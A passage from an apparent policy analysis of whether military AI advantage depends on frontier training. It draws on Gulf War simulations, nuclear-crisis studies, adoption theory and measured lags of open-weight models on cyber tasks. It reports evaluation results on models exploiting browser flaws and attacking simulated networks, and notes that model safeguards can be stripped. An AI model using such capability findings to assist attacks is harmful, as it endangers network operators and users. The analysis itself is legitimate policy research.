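| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

In another run, the Americans had all their technology and the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the American formation arrived strung out, as a badly trained unit might, and lost more than 25 vehicles.

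Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little when two skilled armies fight. He therefore warned against paying for new weapons by cutting training.

His numbers also support a more favourable view of technology. Against Iraqis who had warning but poor positions, thermal sights reduced American losses from 39 vehicles to about 2. Technology lost most of its value only when the defenders had both warning and good positions, and the simulation assumed they matched American skill in everything else. Few armies are that good, so a state with better weapons could expect a large advantage over most opponents, as long as its own troops were skilled.

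The main weakness is that the simulations cover one battle and depend on how their programmers represented it. None of the eight runs that Biddle describes combined older American technology with an error-free defence, so they do not show exactly how much technology helped against a skilled enemy. With the newer technology, the attackers lost almost 50 of their 68 vehicles to an error-free defence, so the technology can have saved at most about 20, compared with 38 when the Iraqis made both mistakes.

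Daryl Press, a political scientist, objected that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough without the other. He pointed to the Marines' success at Burqan with older equipment, and to Wadi al Batin, where he thought the armour of the American M1 tank made it almost invulnerable. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which usually means fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, Iraqi gunners with at least 76 tanks scored no more than 11 hits but destroyed four M1s.

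Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press asked why the war was one-sided, while Biddle asked why it was so much more one-sided than the Israeli victory of 1967. Press's question may be more useful to a government deciding whether it needs a technical lead, since winning matters more than winning with record low losses. If Press is right, a skilled army could have won without the best weapons.

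### Predicting who wins

Biddle extended his argument to other wars in *Military Power* (2004). The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes his three groups of existing explanations for victory, which credit greater numbers, better technology or force employment (how an army uses its troops and weapons). Biddle thought force employment had received too little attention. Since late in the First World War, skilled armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, and coordinating infantry, tanks and artillery, methods he called the modern system.

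Biddle tested the theory with statistics, simulations and case studies. In the statistical tests, standard measures of national capability predicted the winner no better than a coin flip. One case study was the British attack near Caen in July 1944. The British had many more tanks than the Germans and controlled the air, but the Germans had arranged their defences in depth and stopped the attack after a few miles. The British lost hundreds of tanks.

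This finding is weaker evidence against technology than it appears. A country's total wealth or military spending is a poor measure of the forces it sends to a particular battle. Weak states that expect to lose will also usually avoid fighting, so many easy victories for the stronger side are missing from the data. Assessments of force employment may be biased too, because historians who know that an army won may be inclined to judge its methods as skilful.

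Michael Beckley, another political scientist, analyzed 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that income per person was the best single predictor of victory, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010). Richer countries usually have better technology, but also better infrastructure and better-educated soldiers. Beckley's result therefore fits Biddle's view that technology works best when its users are skilled, but it cannot show how much technology and skill each contribute.

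Finding software flaws resembles the Gulf War case in some ways. A better model helps an attacker most against a rival that repairs its software slowly and connects too many of its computers, and less against one that repairs quickly and keeps critical systems separate. If Biddle's results carry over, a state could reduce the danger from a rival's lead by correcting its own mistakes, though it might have to correct nearly all of them.

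### Nuclear crises: whether a larger arsenal helps

Nuclear crises test whether a military lead brings political results when neither side uses its best weapons. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* appeared to reach opposite conclusions on this question.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig treated a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, in which each side lets the danger of war grow until one gives way. He argued that a state with a larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one, even if both sides could retaliate after an attack.

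In a hypothetical crisis, a state values winning at 10 more than backing down and considers nuclear war 100 worse than backing down. It should stand firm if the chance of war is below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If a larger arsenal made war only 80 worse, the limit would rise to about 11 per cent. But an opponent that still considered war 100 worse and valued winning at 15 would accept a risk of up to about 13 per cent. A modest difference in how much the two sides care about winning can therefore outweigh a substantial difference in arsenals.

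Kroenig studied 52 observations of nuclear-armed states facing nuclear-armed opponents in crises. He found that states with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional forces and for how states choose to enter crises. He also found some support for the idea that political stakes matter. The main weakness is the small number of cases, since the 52 observations count each of 26 pairs of opponents once from each side. The United States also had the larger arsenal in many of these contests, so it is hard to separate the effect of its warheads from that of its other strengths.

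In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat demands that another state change its behavior, for example by giving up territory, while a deterrent threat warns it not to act. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed with compellent threats, even after allowing for how states choose whom to threaten. They argued that nuclear weapons are a poor way to seize territory and that using them as punishment would do the attacker too much harm.

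Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, particularly when nuclear powers made only some of the threats. Kroenig (2013) raised a more serious objection on the blog Duck of Minerva. By his count, a nuclear-armed challenger was significantly less likely to succeed in 10 of the 29 statistical models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's online appendix. Some other models suggested that having weaker conventional forces also helped a challenger. Kroenig thought it absurd that weakness should help a state coerce others and concluded that the data were biased.

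Ten results out of 29 are more than chance would normally produce, but the models are variations on the same data, so a single unusual pattern could appear in many of them. A reader of the blog suggested that weak states make threats only when the odds favour them. Kroenig answered that Sechser and Fuhrmann had checked for this and ruled it out.

#### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
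|---|---|---|
| Cases | Crises between nuclear-armed states | Compellent threats by states with and without nuclear weapons |
| Main comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller arsenal | Nuclear weapons against none |
| Success | A state achieves its goals in the crisis | The target gives in to the demand |

Because of these differences, a single event can support both conclusions. Suppose a state with 50 nuclear weapons demands that a state with 500 withdraw its troops from an island. The state with 500 refuses, and the other drops its demand. Kroenig would count this as a win for the state with nuclear superiority, while Sechser and Fuhrmann would count it as a failed threat by a nuclear-armed state. Both studies could therefore be right if a larger arsenal helps a state resist demands but not impose its own.

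The choice of cases also determines what a null result means. Nuclear powers have rarely added an explicit nuclear threat to a compellent demand, as Sechser and Fuhrmann's later chapter *Standoffs* notes. Their data therefore mostly test whether owning nuclear weapons gives a state unspoken influence, not whether a much larger arsenal would help in a confrontation where both sides fear nuclear war.

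Both studies can also miss successes that happen before a crisis begins. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that states enter and leave crises according to their interests and capabilities. A weak state that does not care much about an issue will concede early, and researchers may never record a crisis. The remaining weak states care a great deal, so they look unusually successful. Statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions about confrontations that never took place.

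*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a broader explanation for the conflicting findings. Nuclear crises work in different ways, so the estimated effect of nuclear weapons changes with the cases, models and definitions that researchers choose. If so, an average across all crises would be a poor guide to any particular one. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, returns to the question of relative arsenal size. Its title suggests that what matters instead is whether a state's weapons would survive an attack, which is close to the first of Nixon's criteria for nuclear sufficiency.

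Even if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right about nuclear threats, their explanation would not apply to using AI to break into networks, which would harm an attacker far less than a nuclear war. But a lead in AI may be harder to turn into a threat. If a government threatened to break into a rival's power grid, the rival might not believe it without proof, and the proof would help the rival find and fix the flaw.

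### Adoption: what it takes to use a technology

If skill determines how much an army gains from its weapons, two armies with the same AI model may perform very differently. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on the financial intensity and organisational capital the innovation requires. Financial intensity is how much each unit costs and whether the state can draw on commercial technology to build it. Organisational capital is a military's ability to change, which depends on its willingness to experiment, how narrowly it defines its main task and how set its habits are.

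Horowitz expected expensive innovations to favour rich states that already lead. Innovations that require militaries to reorganise can favour newcomers, because successful militaries have more habits to give up. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it by the Second. Suicide bombing cost little, yet some established armed groups never adopted it, partly because it did not fit how they operated.

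The theory's weak point is that organisational capital is difficult to measure in advance. A researcher who already knows which military adopted an innovation can easily find signs that the military was flexible. The small number of major innovations also makes the theory hard to test statistically.

An open-weight model removes much of the financial requirement, since a state does not have to pay for the original training. The state still has to pay for chips, electricity, secure networks and engineers. It may also have to make organizational changes that open weights do not help with, such as letting junior officers act on a model's advice, changing how units share data, and retiring equipment that influential commanders want to keep.

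Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2023) argues that AI is likely to affect armed forces in the way electricity did. Both are general-purpose technologies, which can improve many activities and lead to further inventions. Electricity changed communications, ships, factories and much else, but only over decades, as people developed equipment that used it and learned the necessary skills. Ding and Dafoe therefore expected AI's military effects to be broad and slow, and to favour countries with many skilled engineers and close links between civilian industry and the military.

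Their evidence comes mainly from electricity, so it is better for showing that a technology's effect can be slow than for predicting how long AI's will take. The delay for AI may be shorter, because an army can copy new software to thousands of existing computers in a day, while electricity needed wires, generators and motors. But the army would still have to test the software, train people and change procedures.

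#### How a state can lead with a public model

Suppose a military's adoption capacity is the share of its model's capability that it turns into performance. States A and B both use a public model with a capability of 100. A turns 60 per cent of it into performance and B turns 40 per cent, so A leads by 60 to 40 without training a frontier model. If B trained a frontier model with a capability of 130, its performance would rise only to 52. B would need a model with a capability above 150 to overtake A.

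A state can gain a lead in time by getting a model earlier or by putting it into service faster. If two states download the same model on the same day, and one puts it into service in four months while the other takes ten, the faster state has a six-month lead. It would have the same lead if it trained its own model six months before an equal public one appeared and both states took equally long to put their models into service. Slow adoption can also outweigh early access. A state that gets its model six months early but takes 12 months to put it into service will be two months behind a rival that does so with the public model in four.

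This is strong evidence against the claim that only frontier training can give a lead. It is weaker evidence that a state would be content to stop such training, because a government that values its relative position may want both the better model and the better army. Under a reciprocal halt, though, rivals could still compete through adoption, much as the naval powers competed in cruisers after limiting battleships. A state confident in its armed forces might even prefer this, since a rival that downloads a model still has to train its own officers.

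### Shared knowledge and faster fielding

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an American army researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, comparing it with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has long been in textbooks, but only nine countries have built a bomb, largely because enriched uranium and precision equipment are hard to get. The ideas behind AI spread just as freely through research papers and open-weight models, and the chips are commercial products that many countries can buy.

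Dotterrer concluded that advantage will depend on computing power, skilled people and speed of adoption. The computing power has to be where soldiers need it, because ships, aircraft and forward bases may have to run a model on small computers without a reliable connection. An excellent model in a distant data centre could be useless to them. Soldiers also need engineers who understand both the software and the military task. The US Army trains officers for this, but he cited evidence that those who join the programme have worse promotion prospects than officers in general.

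Speed matters in this argument because any exclusive advantage is short-lived. If an army spends a year testing a model that its rivals can match in months, it may never use the model while it is ahead. The Pentagon has made adoption speed a target for the same reason. Dotterrer also relied on the view that close links between China's civilian industry and its armed forces help the country field new technology quickly.

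Dotterrer argues from recent examples and does not measure how fielding speed has affected any battle. He belonged to the first group of officers in the army's AI training programme, which gives him useful experience and perhaps a reason to value such programmes highly. His account leaves a role for frontier training. He counts America's strong AI companies among its advantages, and a military that fields models quickly would gain more from an early model than a slow military would.

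### Narrow systems against frontier models

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, go further and question whether the most capable general models matter most in war. They argue that American policy is wrong to measure the danger of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by the computing power used to train it. Their counterexamples are task-specific systems, which do one job using specialised data and need far less computation.

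Ukraine's armed forces use large numbers of AI models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs. The models run on chips about 14 times less powerful than the NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip. In China, people assembled a set of images called Zhousidun to train a model to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

Such systems can make it much cheaper to destroy an enemy's equipment. If a small model guides a drone costing thousands of dollars to a vehicle costing millions, the defender may run out of money or vehicles first. Gupta and Reddie argue that a rival of the United States therefore needs only enough capability to exploit weaknesses in American forces, and does not have to match American frontier models. Both ways of valuing AI apply here, because the attacker wants a relative military advantage but needs only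 a sufficient model to get it.

The examples show that small models can be useful in war, but they do not compare their effects with those of frontier models. Ukraine's drones also depend on pilots, factories and communications, and their value changes as Russia improves its jamming. The Zhousidun images show that somebody wanted to recognise destroyers, but not that they could hit one. The case for small models is much stronger for recognising targets than for finding software flaws or designing weapons, where broad knowledge of programming or science may help.

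Gupta and Reddie say that the United States should encourage frontier training for the sake of competitiveness, but their argument suggests that a halt would leave much military AI untouched. Training a model with only millions of parameters would normally take far too little computation for the MIRI draft agreement to restrict it. A government could therefore give up frontier training and still build better drones, but it could not rely on the agreement to stop its rivals from building them too.

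### When a better model makes adoption easier

Studies of past wars treat a technology and the ability to use it as separate. This was reasonable in 1991, when having a thermal sight did not make a tank crew better at digging positions. A much stronger general model might supply some of that ability. It could write the software that connects old equipment, shrink other models to fit on a drone, play the enemy in exercises or warn a commander about gaps in a defensive plan. It could also help build the narrow systems that Gupta and Reddie describe, so a lead in general models might become a lead in specialised ones.

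In the earlier example, B fell short with a frontier model of 130 because it turned only 40 per cent of the model's capability into performance. If the model helped B raise that share to 50 per cent, B would reach 65 and overtake A, which had 60 from the public model. A better model would then be worth much more than its capability alone suggests, and A's lead in adoption would be less secure.

How much this matters depends on what holds a military back. A model can make up for a shortage of programmers more easily than it can change promotion rules, settle a dispute between two services or persuade a general to trust a machine. Officers also have to check its work, and Biddle's simulations suggest that a single remaining mistake can be very damaging against a well-equipped enemy. Public models can already help with some of the technical tasks, so the case for frontier training depends on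 how much more the next model could do and how long rivals would take to get something similar.

If a stronger model did remove most of these barriers, the military worst at adoption could gain the most from it. A government with many chips but a slow, rigid army might then be less willing to accept a halt than one whose army already uses public models well.

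## Measurements: how far frontier models lead open ones, and for how long

Open-weight models have recently taken about three to eight months to match the best closed models, depending on who measured the gap and which tests they used. The tests, which cover programming, science, mathematics and hacking, show roughly how long a leader has before others have a similar model, but an army also needs to know what it could do in that time.

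### The newest lags

Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests and counting how long ago a closed model did as well as the open one does now. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Barry applied a version of the index to cyber tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner level to work that normally takes ten years' experience. It also built simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

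The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which adapts a method from school examinations. CAISI assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of solving the task. A statistical program then finds the abilities that best fit the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in this way in the spring and reported its results for GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

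| Published | Measured by | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the best models | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the best models since January | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
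| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

In the most recent count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

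The measured gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, its model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. It was five months behind on AISI's short tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's tests. In mathematics it came within a few points of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model that spring, but on a software test that CAISI had never published, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

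CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included unpublished questions, which developers cannot train their models on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from hosting companies that may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models itself.

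The measured lag also depends on which closed model one counts from. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0) and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). It was more than eight months behind if one counts from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if one counts from Gemini 3 Pro's.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, and Barry's later figure for cyber is at the upper end of AISI's range. These researchers used different tests on different models, and AISI's new result rests on only two.

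### Open against closed, and Chinese against American

The lag between open and closed models differs from the lag between China and the United States. AISI measured how long it takes for a capability to become public. CAISI has instructions to assess international AI competition, so it compared the best Chinese models with the best American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons mostly involved the same models, because the leading open models were Chinese and the leading closed models were American.

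Chinese companies also sell closed models, but the ones they have released do not seem far ahead of their open ones. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 in spring 2026, slightly less than the open Kimi K2.6. Tests of released models cannot measure what either country keeps private. A developer has a finished model for some time before releasing it and could give its own government access during that time.

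American open models have been weaker than Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 140.8 on the index in August 2025, when an open model from Alibaba had reached 145.8. By Raschka's count, Amazon's model was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, existing models would remain available, but new public models might trail the frontier by about six months instead of three.

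For a state without a leading AI company, the lag also depends on whether it can buy closed models. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes an OpenAI researcher advertising GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of November 2026, for $20 a month. A foreign army could use such a model for ordinary programming without any lag. It would be much less willing to send war plans to an American company, which could read them or cut off its access, so the lag of open models is the relevant one for secret work.

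### Why months are a poor measure of military advantage

An army that knows how many months open models lag behind the frontier still doesn't know how much better frontier models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. This matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

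The difference in scores was larger by late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime. Raschka still put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. A large jump by a closed model increases the difference in scores immediately, but the lag grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

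#### Converting months into task length

One way to turn months into capability is to look at how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that this length was doubling about every eight months for cyber tasks. AISI then saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, so suppose the length now doubles every four months. A lag of *t* months corresponds to a factor of 2 raised to the power *t*/4:

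- With a lag of 4 months, the leader's model can complete tasks 2 times as long.
- With a lag of 7 months, it can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long.

At the older rate of eight months, the same lags would give factors of only 1.4 and 1.8.

This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes steady progress, but actual progress comes in jumps. It also assumes that open models trail by the same number of months on long tasks as on short ones, but AISI found a longer lag for GLM-5.2 on its simulated networks. A model that can do a two-hour task instead of a one-hour task does not make an army twice as strong. The extra hour could be worth a great deal if breaking into an important network takes an expert 90 minutes, but it is worth nothing if every useful job takes 30 minutes.

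#### Converting scores into chances of success

CAISI's method allows a more direct comparison. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The following figures come from applying that ratio to tasks of different difficulty.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
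|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 12% |

The same gap matters little on easy tasks but a lot on hard ones, such as finding a flaw that nobody else can find. CAISI's method puts every task on one scale of difficulty, so the table could be wrong for a task that one of the models is unusually good or bad at.

A score that gives marks for partial progress can also hide a complete failure at the last stage. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It got 32 per cent of the available marks, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Attackers care most about the last stage, running any program on the target computer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)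 reports that the American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

Kimi K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed model completed it in seven of ten. If each attempt by Kimi K3 has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, almost as high as the best closed model's success rate on a single attempt.

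Open models can also be cheap enough to run many times. AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts would not help with a step that the cheaper model can never complete. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas failed attempts on a real military network might alert its defenders.

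A model can be months behind the frontier and still be good enough to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The defenders' problem here was the delay in sending out updates, which a better model would not remove unless it helped them send updates sooner.

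None of the tests measured military performance, which also depends on a military's capacity to adopt the technology. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. For a drone or a forward base with only small computers, a lag of up to a year may be more realistic than one of four months.

### How a lead leaks away

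Followers can avoid repeating some of a leader's work through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many thousands of questions and adjusts its own model until it gives similar answers. The copy can cost much less to develop than the original because the leader has already paid to find out what good answers look like.

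Tom's Hardware says distillation is widely believed to explain much of the Chinese companies' progress, though several of the companies deny it. The Decoder suggested that it might also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refused to write attacks, because a model trained on refusals would learn little about hacking. But Kimi K3's developers may also have had less computing power or cared less about hacking, and the test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

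Publication spreads methods as well as models. DeepSeek reduced its training costs by using only 37 billion of a model's 671 billion parameters at a time and by using lower-precision arithmetic. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that public technical reports describe both methods, so any research team can use them. The American companies can read these reports too, so publication does not always help the follower more than the leader.

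A leader can also lose its lead even if its secrets stay secure. If a competitor trains an equally good model and publishes the weights, everyone has the capability, whatever the leader decides about its own model.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey combines these routes in a simple formula. Each route has a rate, the chance per month that a rival obtains an adequate substitute that way, and the formula adds the rates. Suppose the routes are distillation, theft and the rival's own research, and each alone would take 12 months on average. With all three open, the average is four months, because the rival needs only one to succeed. If the leader blocks distillation completely, the average rises to six months.

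Blocking a route therefore lengthens a lead but seldom makes it permanent. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide the reasoning their models write before answering. The United States also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware suggested that these measures could extend the lag of Chinese models to nine months. In September, Mozilla had estimated a lag of three to six months for open models in general. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and Raschka's December count shows no sign of it yet for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

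### Restricted release

The companies with the best cyber models began to limit access to them in 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, gave selected security companies two weeks to evaluate the model and then published its weights.

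Registration can preserve a lead by stopping a rival from simply buying the capability or collecting the outputs it would need for distillation. The rival can still do its own research, steal the weights or use a registered organisation as a front.

Restricted release also changes what the measured lags mean. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards before testing them, so its scores measure what the models can do for someone with special access. An ordinary customer gets a version that blocks many hacking requests. Kimi K3 did not refuse such requests, and anyone with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards. An open model may therefore be more useful to a hacker without special access than a closed model with higher scores. A government with special access has a lead over such a hacker that is closer to the full six or seven months that Barry measured.

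AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar models become public. Commey warns that restriction may delay the wrong people. A large state can steal or build a substitute, while a hospital or a small software project usually cannot. If a rival state already has an equally good model, keeping one's own model private does not reduce that state's capability. It can still slow criminals and weaker states, but it also slows one's own defenders.

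The effect on weaker states can be large. Suppose a major power would take four months on average to find a substitute, and a small state 24 months. After six months, there would be a 22 per cent chance that the major power still lacked one and a 78 per cent chance that the small state did. Publishing the model then would add about three and a half times as much expected capability to the small state as to the major power. A leader that worries mainly about one strong rival therefore gains less from secrecy than a leader that worries about many weak ones.

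### Whether a head start is long enough to use

A head start has no military value if it ends before the army has put the model to work. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders deploy a model before a rival finds a substitute and before the developer releases it to everyone. If μ is the rate of deployment, λ is the rate at which the rival finds a substitute, and τ is the length of the exclusive window, the chance is

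μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that deployment beats the rival when nobody publishes the model. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes within the window.

As an illustration, if the mean deployment time is three months, the rival's mean is four months and the exclusive window is one month, the rates are 1/3 and 1/4 per month. The first factor is then 0.57 and the second is 0.44, so deployment comes first about 25 per cent of the time. Without any public release, it comes first about 57 per cent of the time. Four months is close to several of the measured lags, but nobody has measured how quickly armies deploy such models.

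| Time before public release | Deployment takes 3 months on average | Deployment takes 1 month on average |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 14% | 37% |
| 1 month | 25% | 57% |
| 3 months | 47% | 78% |
| 6 months | 55% | 80% |
| No public release | 57% | 80% |

Under these assumptions, an army that takes an average of one month to deploy a model gains as much from a one-month window as an army that averages three months gains from permanent secrecy. An army that averages a year would come first only 25 per cent of the time, even if nobody ever published the model.

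The army may still gain very little from coming first. With the original inputs and a one-month window, it can expect only about four days of exclusive use, averaged over its successes and failures. Without public release, it can expect about 2.3 months. A few days might be enough to copy secrets from an enemy network, but not to retrain a division.

The formula overstates the chance of finishing deployment within a short window, because it assumes that deployment is equally likely to finish in any week, including the first, if it has not finished already. Real projects have a minimum length, since somebody has to test the software and train its users. If deployment always takes exactly three months, a one-month window is always too short. Under that assumption, and without public release, the army would come first 47 per cent of the time instead of 57.

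Commey's model also treats access as all or nothing and concerns the protection of computer systems, so it fits cyber defence better than other military uses. An attacker needs less time in one respect, because it can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to repair every system that contains the flaw. The formula also leaves out the time the rival needs to deploy its substitute.

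A government that wanted a longer head start could ask for exclusive military access to new models before their public release. By this calculation, such access would be most useful to an army that already deploys software quickly, and would do little to keep rivals from finding substitutes.

### The public baseline if frontier training stopped

There is little direct evidence on how a worldwide halt would affect public models. The effect depends partly on whether the halt applied to followers. A developer that trains a model only to match the best existing one is not doing frontier training in the strict sense. If a treaty allowed such training, open models could keep improving until they reached the frozen frontier. That would take four to eight months at the measured lags, though Gan's example gives 12 months for a follower that starts six months behind.

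The MIRI draft would prevent most of this catching up. Epoch AI estimates that the open models Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is four to six times the draft's limit. Under that limit, the best closed models would stay ahead unless somebody stole or published their weights.

Under a computing limit, a lag in months would no longer indicate how long a company needs to reach the present frontier. Companies four months behind today expect to reach it in about four months, but under the limit they might not reach it for years. The eight points that separated open and closed models on Epoch AI's index in early 2026 would become a fixed difference in capability.

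A computing limit would not entirely stop the gap from changing. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index, almost as much as GPT-5, although Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than a tenth as much computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the comparison suggests that better methods could raise the baseline considerably under a fixed computing limit, unless the draft's research restrictions prevented it.

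People could also get more from models they already have. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes how a smaller model can outperform a larger one on reasoning tasks if given more time on each answer, and how engineers can connect models to search tools and to programs that check their work. Anyone with enough chips could use these methods, so a state with many data centres could get more from the same public model than a rival with few, even if neither trained a new one.

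Some uses of the baseline would lose value with age, because a model's information about software and weapons would gradually become outdated unless users supplied newer information. Cyber defenders might benefit if models stopped improving, because they could use the best available model to look for flaws in their own systems and repair them without a stronger one appearing a few months later. They would still have to finish the repairs, because attackers could use the same model to search unrepaired systems.

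## Documents and surveys: what governments, militaries and the public ask for

The United States government wants its armed forces to have the newest AI models and to stay ahead of China's armed forces, and officials have sometimes made both demands in the same document. An army can get the newest models by buying what everyone else can buy, but it needs something its rivals lack to stay ahead of them. Officials have rarely stated how large a lead would be enough.

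### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

Before 2022, the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, an approach Sullivan (2022) called a "sliding scale" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. Sullivan, who advised President Joe Biden, thought this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where he wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

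*The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the older policy as blocking exports to China that were likely to serve a military purpose or would weaken the American lead in commercial technologies with military uses. Less than a month after the speech, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips much more broadly. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* concluded that the new rules would in effect dramatically slow China's development, or even freeze it.

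Both policies aim for relative advantage, but only the older one defines a lead that is large enough. Suppose the United States has a capability of 120 and China has 100. If American officials want a lead of at least 15, a mutual halt at these levels satisfies them. If they want the largest possible lead, they have to compare the current 20-point lead with the one they expect from a race. Halting is worse for them if they would otherwise extend the lead to 30, and better if China would otherwise narrow it to 10.

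Sullivan was talking about chips and what American companies may sell, not which models they may train. Export controls preserve a lead by slowing the rival, as a reciprocal halt would. So his speech is good evidence that American officials feared Chinese progress, but weak evidence that they would refuse any limit on American progress.

### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

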